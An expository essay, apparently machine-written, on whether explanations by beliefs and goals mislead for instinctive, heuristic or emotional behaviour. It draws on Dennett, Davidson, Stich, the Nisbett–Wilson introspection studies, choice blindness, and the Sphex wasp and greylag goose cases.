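# Do explanations by beliefs and goals mislead when behaviour is instinctive, heuristic or emotional?

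## What an intentional model is and how it yields a prediction

An intentional model explains or predicts behaviour by ascribing to someone beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. People use such models constantly, as when they say that a neighbour is carrying an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. Philosophers call the everyday use of mental terms to explain and predict behaviour folk psychology, and economists have a formal version of it in rational choice theory. Critics doubt that either is reliable when behaviour comes from instinct, a rule of thumb or emotion.

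A woman wants to lose weight and knows what is in chocolate cake, but she eats a slice anyway. Someone predicting from her goal and her knowledge would have expected her to refuse it. After watching her eat, they could say that she wanted the cake, and that would hardly be false. But she may have eaten it because the plate was within reach or because a phone call had upset her, in which case "she wanted it" leaves out most of the explanation. If a friend asks why she ate it, she may say that it was a colleague's birthday and refusing would have been rude.

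Three questions are easily confused here: whether the model would have predicted that she would eat the cake, whether it correctly identifies the cause, and whether she could have given that explanation herself. The answers can differ. After twenty years with her, her husband may correctly predict that she will eat the cake but be wrong about why, and she may sincerely give a reason that played no part in her eating it.

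### Dennett's recipe and the three stances

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called the method of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires the intentional stance, and *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes it in unusual detail. The predictor first decides to treat something as a rational agent. Then she works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. She credits it with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. A man who was awake and watching while someone loaded a gun knows that it is loaded, and few people will believe him if he denies it. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a trick of the light, and even that explanation involves mostly true beliefs. For example, someone who mistakenly believes that there is a snake on the barstool is still right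 that he seems to see one.

The predictor next attributes desires to the agent and, as with beliefs, chooses the ones the agent ought to have. These include basic desires, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and desires for whatever the agent believes is a means to them. The predictor starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as needed, though Dennett thought that in the worst cases there is no fact about exactly what the person believes. The predictor then uses a little practical reasoning to work out what such an agent ought to do, and predicts that the agent will do it.

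Predicting behaviour from beliefs and goals doesn't require examining anyone's brain. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. People who have never heard of a maze experiment can still predict that the mouse will go towards the cheese.

Dennett contrasted this method with two others. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one predicts it from how it is built or evolved to work, without assuming that it reasons. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the outside, whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, its design is no longer a guide, and one has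 to go back to physics. Each move away from physics requires less information but adds an assumption. The design stance assumes that nothing has broken, and the intentional stance assumes in addition that the design is good enough for the system to do the sensible thing. Dennett's main example in 1971 was the chess computer, which was by then too complicated for even its designers to predict from its program. An opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it.

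Dennett's story about Mrs Gardner illustrates how much calculation an intentional model can avoid. A Martian who can calculate the path of every particle competes with an ordinary human at making predictions. Both hear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call in her kitchen. Someone she calls "dear" is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one holding a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after computing an enormous number of interactions, including the braking at an intersection five miles away that prevents a collision. He cannot see how the human knew that the person who left the car to buy the wine would get back in.

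The human predictor can manage with so little because her prediction is vague. She doesn't know which route the car will take or which wine is in the bag. Dennett acknowledged that the method has the same limit in real cases. It cannot predict a stockbroker's exact trades, though it may support great confidence that he will not buy utilities today. In chess, it reduces a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. The example is also an easy one, because the people in it have announced a plan and are calmly carrying it out. Dennett wrote that the strategy works with people almost all the time, but he supported this with thought experiments and familiar examples, not a count of correct and incorrect predictions.

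### Reasons as causes, and reasons with numbers

Dennett's recipe is mainly for predicting behaviour. For explaining it, the usual starting point is *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, a collection whose opening essay first appeared in 1963. Davidson held that a person who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. He called the pair the primary reason. The dieter, for example, likes eating chocolate cake and believes that the cake on the plate is chocolate. Pro attitudes include moral principles, settled tastes and even the briefest urges. Davidson wrote that a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think it worth doing, even at the moment he yields. In the same way, the dieter can eat the cake intentionally, and for a reason, while judging that she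 would do better to leave it, because the reason with the most causal force need not be the one she thinks best.

Davidson also claimed that the primary reason causes the action. Many of his contemporaries denied this, and according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the rise and fall of the idea, Davidson was mainly responsible for making it the dominant view again. He argued that the "because" in "she did it because she had this reason" must be causal, since a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, yet not for that reason. The dieter may like cake and also wish not to offend her colleague. Both attitudes make sense of what she did, and only a fact about causes can settle which of them moved her.

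Even a desire that causes an action may not be the reason for it, as Davidson showed with a variation on Oedipus. Suppose Oedipus is hurrying along the road, intent on killing his father, when he finds a surly old man in his way and kills him to get past. The old man is his father. Oedipus's desire to kill his father caused the killing, but it was not his reason for killing the old man. To be the reason for an action, a desire has to cause it in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right way is.

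The account also doesn't let us predict which of two conflicting desires a person will act on. Davidson's example was the truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will, if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. Nobody can check in advance whether another desire will override, and the same is true in the dieter's case.

Expected-utility theory, the economists' version, meets the difficulty with numbers. The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Expected utility has the same form, with utilities, which measure how strongly the person prefers each outcome, in place of payoffs such as money. For an act A with possible outcomes o:

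EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome if the person does A, and U(o) is its utility. The probabilities represent the person's beliefs and the utilities represent their desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely. If she takes an umbrella, she will be dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has a utility of 5. If she leaves it, she will be wet if it rains, with a utility of 0, and dry and unencumbered if it doesn't, with a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she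 should leave it. The prediction therefore depends on how strongly she prefers some outcomes to others, as well as on how she ranks them.

The philosopher David Lewis (1974) wrote in *Radical Interpretation* that decision theory is "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", set out systematically, rather than an esoteric science. But people use the theory for different purposes. It can be a standard for how one ought to choose, a description of how people do choose, or a device for predicting their choices with no claim about the mental process behind them. Correct predictions from such a device do not establish what caused the choices.

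As Davidson explained, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed a way to measure a person's degrees of belief and strengths of preference from choices alone. For example, a man might be offered two bets. One gives him $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it does not, and the other reverses the outcomes. If he does not care which bet he gets, he must think rain as likely as not. One can then use bets on rain to measure his other preferences, and use those preferences to measure his other degrees of belief. Davidson admired the method but noted that the theory yields no predictions unless the person's beliefs and values stay the same between the measurement and the choice. A dieter's preferences at breakfast may be a poor guide to her preferences at four o'clock with cake in front of her.

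### Instinct, heuristics and emotion

Instinctive behaviour is triggered by a cue through a largely unlearned mechanism and doesn't require the person or animal to represent a goal. For example, a spectator behind a glass screen flinches when a ball flies at her face, even though she knows the glass will stop it. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that uses a little information and ignores the rest, such as when a shopper buys the brand he recognises without reading any labels.

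It matters where an emotion comes from. An integral emotion arises from the decision at hand, such as the fear a swimmer feels while deciding whether to jump from the high board. An incidental emotion has an unrelated source. A manager who turns down a request for leave after arriving angry from a traffic jam may be acting partly on that anger. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that emotions are powerful and predictable drivers of decisions, sometimes harmful and sometimes beneficial. If the effects are predictable, a model that includes the emotion might forecast an emotional choice.

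An intentional model can explain some emotional behaviour. In one of Davidson's examples, a man leaves a cocktail party because he is claustrophobic, and his claustrophobia gives his reason for leaving, since people want to get away from what they fear. Fear also makes people scream, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) points out, a scream of terror is unintentional and the person has no reason for it. Blushing is similar, and people tend to explain it much as they explain the behaviour of inanimate objects.

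An intentional model can still predict behaviour when that behaviour is instinctive. Dennett was willing to say that a clam that believes there is danger will keep its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. This predicts the behaviour adequately, but few biologists would want it as an account of what goes on inside the clam.

### The skill and the model

People who are good at anticipating one another may not be using any model that they could state. In *Two Contrasts*, Dennett (1991) called folk psychology a craft, and said that the theory of folk psychology is an ideology about the craft and might well be false. He compared the craft with the way people handle the physical world. The University of Hong Kong's course notes, *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, illustrate the comparison with spilled water. People jump back when water runs towards the edge of a table and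 stay put if the table has a lip, without using any physics, though they will misjudge a siphon. Lewis took a related view, describing folk psychology as tacit knowledge, like knowledge of grammar.

The skill may also involve less psychology than it seems to. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, John predicts that Betty will stop at a red traffic light. He may have reasoned that she wants to be safe and believes that stopping is safest, but the philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that he just knows that most drivers stop at red lights. Both methods ordinarily give the same prediction. But if the light jams on red at three in the morning, someone relying on the generalisation will still expect Betty to wait, while someone who thinks about what she wants and can see will expect her to drive on before long.

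A husband's success in predicting his wife's behaviour is weak evidence for any particular set of equations, and he may still be able to predict her behaviour even if the equations fail.

### How a model can mislead

An intentional model misleads most plainly when it predicts the wrong behaviour. If a model gives a dieter correct beliefs about cake and only one goal, losing weight, it predicts that the dieter will refuse the cake. If the dieter eats it, the error is at least easy to notice.

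A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason, and the error shows only when circumstances change. Suppose a plate of cake stands beside the dieter's desk every Friday and she always takes a slice. A model that attributes a strong desire for cake to her will be right every week. Then the office moves the plate to a kitchen down the corridor. She will walk there if she was acting on that desire, but she will probably stay at her desk if the sight of the plate was what prompted her. Watching her on earlier Fridays could not have shown which was the cause. The difference matters most to anyone who wants to change behaviour as well as predict it, because the two causes call for different remedies.

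Finally, a model may rule nothing out. Dennett raised this objection to his own view, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. One could describe the lectern as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett answered that the description gave his audience no predictive power they did not already have, because they knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

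Tailoring beliefs and goals to fit behaviour is harder to spot with people, because everyone does it. Dennett observed in 1971 that when a prediction about someone fails, we first adjust our view of what the person knew or wanted (he must not have heard, for example) and only later doubt his rationality. The adjustment is often correct, but if a predictor can always make one, no behaviour can show the predictor to be wrong.

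Davidson met this problem in an experiment with Merrill Carlsmith. Subjects chose between all the pairs in a small set of alternatives, repeatedly over several sessions, and the options were too complex for anyone to remember earlier answers. At first people were inconsistent, preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. These inconsistencies gradually disappeared, although the subjects received no feedback, and after six sessions nearly everyone was consistent. Merely choosing had changed later choices, which contradicted any theory that assumes fixed preferences. Yet when Davidson pooled each person's choices and counted the option chosen more often as the one really preferred, almost no inconsistency remained, even from the early sessions. He took this to show how easily an interpreter can find a rational pattern in what people choose and dismiss the exceptions as slips. The explanation "She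 wanted the cake" may likewise be fitted to her behaviour afterwards, unless someone has estimated the strength of that desire beforehand, perhaps from her other choices, and will count a refused slice as evidence against the estimate.

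## 1971 to 1991: does explaining people by their reasons assume too much rationality?

A method that starts by assuming people are rational looks likely to fail with people who aren't. The American philosopher Stephen Stich pressed this objection against Dennett in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), an essay he first published in 1981. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who takes the intentional stance ascribes the beliefs and desires a person ought to have, and predicts the action that would be rational given them.
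2. People often believe what they ought not to believe, want what they ought not to want, and reason badly.
3. Everyday psychology describes these failings without strain and often predicts them.
4. So the beliefs and desires of the intentional stance are not the ones people ascribe to each other in daily life, and anyone who exchanged the everyday notions for Dennett's would lose the means of describing human error.

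The last step mattered because Dennett was proposing such an exchange. He thought the everyday notions were messy and perhaps incoherent, and he offered cleaner ones that would preserve "the parts of folk psychology worth caring about".

Stich's main example was an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He may have made a mistake working out the setting by hand because the computer was down, or he may have seen an asteroid through the window and forgotten to allow for its gravity. Both are ordinary explanations, but neither could be true of an ideally rational agent, who would believe everything that follows from his other beliefs. Desires raise the same difficulty. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he stares at a bar by the checkout for a minute, then buys it and gobbles it down. Brown, who dislikes hot weather,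 spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection. Brown isn't irrational, but it would be odd to say that he ought to want the spider.

These are still explanations by belief and desire. Smith ate the chocolate because he wanted it and knew what it was. Stich objects to the ideal of rationality that Dennett built into the method, and an intentional model that assumes less rationality could avoid this objection.

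### Revising downward

Stich found two replies in Dennett's work, which he called the hard line and the soft line. A predictor who takes the hard line keeps the ideal of rationality and attributes a failed prediction to a wrong guess about what the person knew or wanted. If predictions keep failing, the predictor stops appealing to beliefs and desires and adopts the design stance, predicting the person's behaviour from observed patterns of response. Dennett thought people occasionally take this attitude towards the insane.

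Stich answered that people don't explain ordinary mistakes this way. When a boy at a lemonade stand hands back two cents too little, his customer assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

Stich granted that some errors do send us looking for hidden motives, and he invented two factory employees to show which. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble, but the entailment depended on a theorem that nobody proved until six months later. Nobody would blame him for missing it. Otto's job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes, but when it flashes he does nothing. Hardly anyone would believe his explanation that he had memorised the rule, saw the light and was paying attention,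 but it just never occurred to him to give the order.

Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they knew, so distance from perfect rationality can't explain why we treat them differently. Stich argued that we do so because we measure others against ourselves. We have all missed difficult implications, but we can't imagine missing the one Otto missed. If Stich is right, explanations by beliefs and desires should work well for familiar mistakes in reasoning and fail for people whose thinking is very unlike the interpreter's.

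Dennett also hinted at an evolutionary defence, that natural selection favours true beliefs and so produces mostly rational creatures. Stich replied that selection favours whatever beliefs are useful. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything resembling it will hold many false beliefs about food, but may live longer as a result. Similarly, an invalid rule of inference can still give the right answer in the conditions where people normally use it. Good heuristics work this way, and someone who predicted behaviour by assuming valid reasoning would be wrong in the conditions where the heuristic fails.

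The soft line concedes more, allowing models of imperfectly rational agents with stated limits on memory or reasoning, and uses evidence to determine which model suits a given person. Dennett wavered about this. In one passage he compared fixing a permitted level of error to adding a rule to chess that counts a game as legal if it has no more than *k* illegal moves. Later he accepted that everyday prediction draws on many generalisations learned from experience, but insisted that people add these to an underlying framework of rationality.

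"Revise downward" gives a prediction that could be wrong only if the predictor makes the revision before seeing the behaviour. A revision made afterwards can fit anything, as can an adjustment to someone's beliefs or goals. In a footnote that Stich quotes, Dennett gave the example of a chess player whose friend warns that the opponent will forget about the knight once the queen moves. This is a real forecast, since the opponent may remember the knight. But the friend based it on watching this opponent, or players in general, rather than on the ideal of rationality. Dennett himself said that a rigorous version of such a hypothesis would belong to the design stance or the physical stance.

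Predictions still depend partly on the ideal of rationality. The friend's warning is useful only because she also expects the opponent to play sensibly with the pieces he does remember. Similarly, for the dieter in the previous section, "She refuses cake unless something has upset her" is a downward revision that someone could write down in advance and check later. The prediction still depends on her knowing what cake is and how to eat it, and adds one specific, observed departure from her goal. The advice to revise downward gives almost no guidance without a rule for which mistakes a person will make and when.

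*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests another check, a "unity condition" under which intentional terms are legitimate only when they bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The dieter's desire for cake would meet this condition if it also explained why she looks into bakery windows and volunteers to organise birthdays. If it only ever explains why she takes a slice when a plate is in front of her, a description of the plate and the reaching would explain as much.

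### Beliefs as causes or as bookkeeping

Dennett's remaining reply was that in some cases there is no fact about what a person believes. He included even mild and familiar conditions such as self-deception, where the method gives no clear answer. He compared working out a person's beliefs in such cases to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. Two different lists of beliefs might predict the same person's behaviour about equally well, and nothing further would settle which was correct.

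This is easier to accept if ascribing beliefs is only a way of calculating what someone will do. Dennett imagined two robots built to match a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's. Sally's program works quite differently but produces the same actions, apart from details such as delays and slips. The three are indistinguishable from the intentional stance, which helps with forecasting because the predictor needn't know which one she is dealing with. But it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what caused the behaviour, because a method that can't tell Mary from Sally can't identify the process that produced either one's actions.

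Stich thought that belief, in the everyday sense, is a state that helps to cause behaviour, and he used one of Dennett's concessions to argue for this. Dennett had allowed that we would be shaken to discover that some apparent people were puppets remotely controlled by Martians. The puppets would be just as predictable after the discovery as before, so if having beliefs were only a matter of being predictable, the discovery shouldn't matter.

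On Stich's view, beliefs and desires are inner causes, so brain science might find that nothing in the head corresponds to them. Dennett's view was designed to avoid this risk. The philosopher Paul Churchland thought brain science would probably find just that. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) he treated folk psychology as an empirical theory and judged it by its record. He argued that it explained little or nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, differences in intelligence, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It had hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, who could use it to explain behaviour about as well as we can. It was also applied to fewer things than before, since people once explained winds and rivers by their moods and purposes. Churchland concluded that folk psychology was probably false and that a mature neuroscience might replace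 it.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor defended explaining people by their beliefs and goals in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by pointing to its daily success. In his example, a stranger phones from Arizona and invites him to lecture next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says which flight he will be on. Days later, and thousands of miles away, he gets off the plane and the stranger is there to meet him. Fodor thought we predict behaviour like this more reliably than we predict the weather.

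Neither argument settles the matter. People don't try to explain most of the things on Churchland's list by reasons, and a theory that doesn't explain sleep can still be right about appointments. Fodor's case is as easy to predict as Mrs Gardner's dinner, and he too didn't count failures. His success may not even be due to the theory he was defending because, as with drivers at red lights, a generalisation would have worked as well. He could have relied on the fact that people usually turn up when they have said they will.

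In *Folk Psychology*, the philosopher Adam Morton compares our understanding of one another with traditional weather lore. A farmer who smells the wind may be right about the harvest while knowing nothing of cold fronts. Morton thinks social life would be impossible if we didn't often anticipate each other correctly, but he points out that we may be right about what someone will do and wrong about why. Based on experiments, he judges our explanations to be more suspect than our beliefs about what people think.

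### Asking people for their reasons

The American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best known of these experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They set up tables in shops, under the guise of a consumer survey, and asked passers-by which of four articles was the best quality. In one study, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. In another, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also favoured those on the right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance. The psychologists found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments.

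Other studies in the series found the same kind of error with word cues. Eighty-one students memorised pairs of words, and learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the cue doubled the target answers from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had said "Tide", students replied that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. People also reported influences that were absent. Ninety students rated a short documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise made no detectable difference to the ratings, yet 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of theirs.

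Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for a reason judge what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than consulting any memory of how they decided. A stocking's weave or sheerness sounds like a reason to prefer it, while its place on a table doesn't. If this is right, someone who took no part in the decision should give the same explanation as the person who made it.

Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this with a job application. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Some files mentioned that she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and some readers expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who saw no file, said how such facts would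 affect such ratings. Because the facts varied from reader to reader, the experimenters could work out each fact's average effect on the ratings.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

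The readers gave accurate reports only about intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count, but the outsiders did just as well there, with a correlation of 0.98. If a stranger could have given the same correct account of a person's reasons, that account is weak evidence that the person looked inward.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants'. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The factor under test may also have been one cause among several, so a participant who named a different cause as more important could have been right. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), the psychologists John Adair and Barry Spinner called Nisbett and Wilson's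 review of earlier research selective, and argued that the new data could reflect participants' responses to cues about what the experimenters expected. They also thought the comparison with outsiders was confounded, because a participant's answer can match an outsider's even when the participant is remembering and only the outsider is guessing.

Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody can say how the spilled coffee changed her rating. The correlations in the table compare averages, so they can't show that any one reader was mistaken about herself.

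*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its causes. Suppose a shopper looks along the table of stockings, comes to think that the right-hand pair is the sheerest, and chooses it for that reason. Her report can truly describe how she decided, even though she doesn't know that the position of the stockings produced her belief. In Davidson's terms she has given her primary reason, and it may well have caused her choice. An intentional model would describe her correctly but be useless for predicting which pair she will take, because nothing in her goals or knowledge favours the right-hand one.

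Newer evidence is more favourable to self-reports. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers estimated the same weights and shortcuts from the choices alone. The correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

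Observers who saw all of someone's choices, and were paid for accuracy, described that person's method less well than the person did. This is hard to reconcile with the view that we know our own reasons only as an outsider would. It doesn't overturn the stockings result, because the attributes of a home were on display and obviously relevant, whereas nobody thinks of a stocking's place on a table as a reason for choosing it.

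The study also found that only 40 per cent of participants chose as the standard economic model predicts, by weighing every attribute and adding up the results. The rest used heuristics, such as looking at one attribute and ignoring the others. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone weighed every attribute, so they may have marked people's accurate reports of how they chose as wrong. According to Morris and colleagues, between a third and a half of participants correctly identified their whole method, two to three times as many as would by chance. The standard model was therefore wrong about how most participants chose, and many of them could have reported that they chose differently.

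### Reasons for choices nobody made

In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with two colleagues, published another test, *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a conjuror's trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in about 13 per cent of cases, or about a quarter if later claims of suspicion are included.

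Those who missed the switch readily explained the choice they supposedly had made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this effect choice blindness. It shows that people can give sincere and fluent reasons for a choice they didn't make, so sincerity and fluency are poor evidence that a reason is the real one. Their reasons for the other choices may still have been true. The choices were also quick and unimportant, and people would probably notice a switch in a more important one, such as which house to buy.

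Asking people for their reasons can also disturb the attitude being measured. In experiments that Wilson and his colleagues published in 1984, some participants analysed why they felt as they did before rating their feelings, and others just gave the rating. Ratings given after analysis predicted later behaviour less well. In one experiment, on dating couples, how happy people said they were predicted reasonably well whether the couple would still be together months later, but much less well if they had first analysed their reasons.

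Wilson and Jonathan Schooler extended the idea in 1991 with an experiment on strawberry jam. Forty-nine students tasted five jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson proposed that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then shift their attitude to match the list. A second experiment, on students choosing courses, supported the same conclusion.

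The jam study is small, and its measure is debatable because a student who disagrees with *Consumer Reports* may simply like different jam. The experiments on behaviour are more relevant to forecasting. If their results hold, someone predicting what a friend will do should ask how much she likes the thing, but not why she likes it.

### Predicting people without their reasons

These findings do less damage to folk psychology if, as the philosopher Kristin Andrews (2012) argues in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, everyday prediction doesn't depend mainly on working out people's reasons. She writes that people do think about each other's beliefs and desires, but more often about emotions, moods, personality, past behaviour and what someone in a given role ought to do. *The Folk Psychological Spiral* (Andrews, 2015) lists ten methods of prediction, only one of which is ascribing beliefs and desires. Anyone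 who has seen Putri drink tea every morning for a year expects her to drink it tomorrow. In a grocery shop, we expect strangers to browse or buy something, but not to sing an aria. We form these expectations from habits and norms, without considering what anyone is thinking. Andrews thinks we need to consider beliefs and desires to predict behaviour only in fairly strange situations, when the usual methods have failed.

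Morton argues that beliefs and desires could hardly be enough to predict what someone will do. Suppose a woman wants a small cup of coffee, and the machine sells only large ones. She might buy a large cup and drink half, sell the other half, or wait until somebody else buys one and offer to pay for half of it. All of these fit her beliefs and desires. We expect her to buy the cup and leave some because that is what we would do. Morton adds another case in *Folk psychology does not exist*, where someone predicts that an acquaintance who likes scenery will go downtown by train because the view from the bus is worse. The predictor has already excluded cycling and hitchhiking without noticing, perhaps from a sense of the acquaintance's personality that he couldn't put into words. Her love of scenery explains why she would choose the train over the bus, but not why he considered only those two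 options.

Morton conjectures that "folk psychology" is a label for a loose collection of skills linked by a shared vocabulary. That would explain how the dieter's husband can succeed where a model of her beliefs and desires fails. He may be relying on what she usually does at parties.

If folk psychology includes every method people use to anticipate each other, as this defence holds, almost no experiment could count against it, and Fodor can no longer attribute its successes to belief and desire. People also make mistakes when they use the other methods. Morton cites evidence that people overestimate how far others will repeat their past behaviour, the error one would expect if they relied on habits and traits. In her book, Andrews set out to describe how people understand one another, not how accurately they do it.

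She does offer one reason why a stated explanation might help predict behaviour even if it gets the causes wrong. Suppose she arrives late for a meeting and says she thought nobody would need her for the first few items, and her colleagues tell her that they did. Whatever really delayed her, she can't use that excuse again, and everyone now expects her to be on time. Similarly, once the dieter has told a friend that she ate the cake because refusing would have been rude, she may find it harder to refuse at the next birthday.

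## 1986 to 2020: actions driven by emotion or instinct

When a greylag goose sees an egg just outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and pulls it back, rocking her bill from side to side so that the egg doesn't roll away. The zoologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described this in 1938. If someone takes the egg away once she has begun to pull, she goes on drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it. An intentional model, in which she wants the egg in the nest and knows how to get it there, seems to fit the retrieval but not the continued pulling without an egg.

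The sight of a roundish object near the nest starts the pull, which continues to the end even if the egg is gone. Biologists call this pull a fixed action pattern. The rocking is a response to the feel of the egg against the bill, so it stops when the egg goes. Someone who knows the cue and the movement can predict the goose's behaviour from the design stance. As with the cake by the dieter's desk, this prediction differs from the intentional one only when someone changes the situation.

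### The wasp that checks her burrow

Philosophers more often cite a well-known story about a female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. In the story, she drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to look round, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to look round again. One wasp supposedly did this forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless behaviour, and Dennett used the story for thirty years, partly to raise the fear that people may be sphexish too.

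In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) reviewed the field reports and found that the evidence was mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the test in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket forty times without changing her behaviour, but at another colony of the same species the wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after a few moves. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw a wasp drop the extra inspection after roughly four to seven rounds on each of three days. A popular science book of 1931 gave both results in a single paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who seems to have taken the story from that book, repeated only Fabre's forty rounds in 1963, and cognitive scientists copied his version.

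The ethologist Gerard Baerends studied a related wasp that hunts caterpillars, and described her behaviour as a chain in which each completed step normally sets up the next. She puts the caterpillar down beside the burrow, digs and goes in, backs out, turns round, grasps the caterpillar and pulls it in. If someone has moved the caterpillar, she can't take the last step and returns to an earlier one. Baerends could make a wasp repeat this loop up to twenty times before she ended it by skipping the step of going into the burrow. Yet wasps of this species can remember what each of several nests needs after inspecting it once.

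In a study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann ran the test on 31 wasps, moving the prey to as many as fifteen spots. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, and nine gave up searching or didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Someone relying on the popular story would have been right about twelve of these wasps, compared with ten at most for someone who reasoned that a wasp wants food in her burrow and will pull it in from wherever it lies.

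### Avoiding what one knows is harmless

People can also respond to a cue that they know is misleading. In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) found that Americans often behave as if they accepted two principles that anthropologists had used to explain magic in traditional cultures. One is that brief contact permanently passes properties from one thing to another, and the other is that acting on an object affects whatever resembles it. People were reluctant to drink juice after someone had stirred a sterilised dead cockroach in it, or to wear a laundered shirt that someone they disliked had worn. They threw darts less accurately at photographs of people they liked. After eating a piece of chocolate fudge, they saw two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a muffin and the other like dog faeces, and were very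 reluctant to eat the second.

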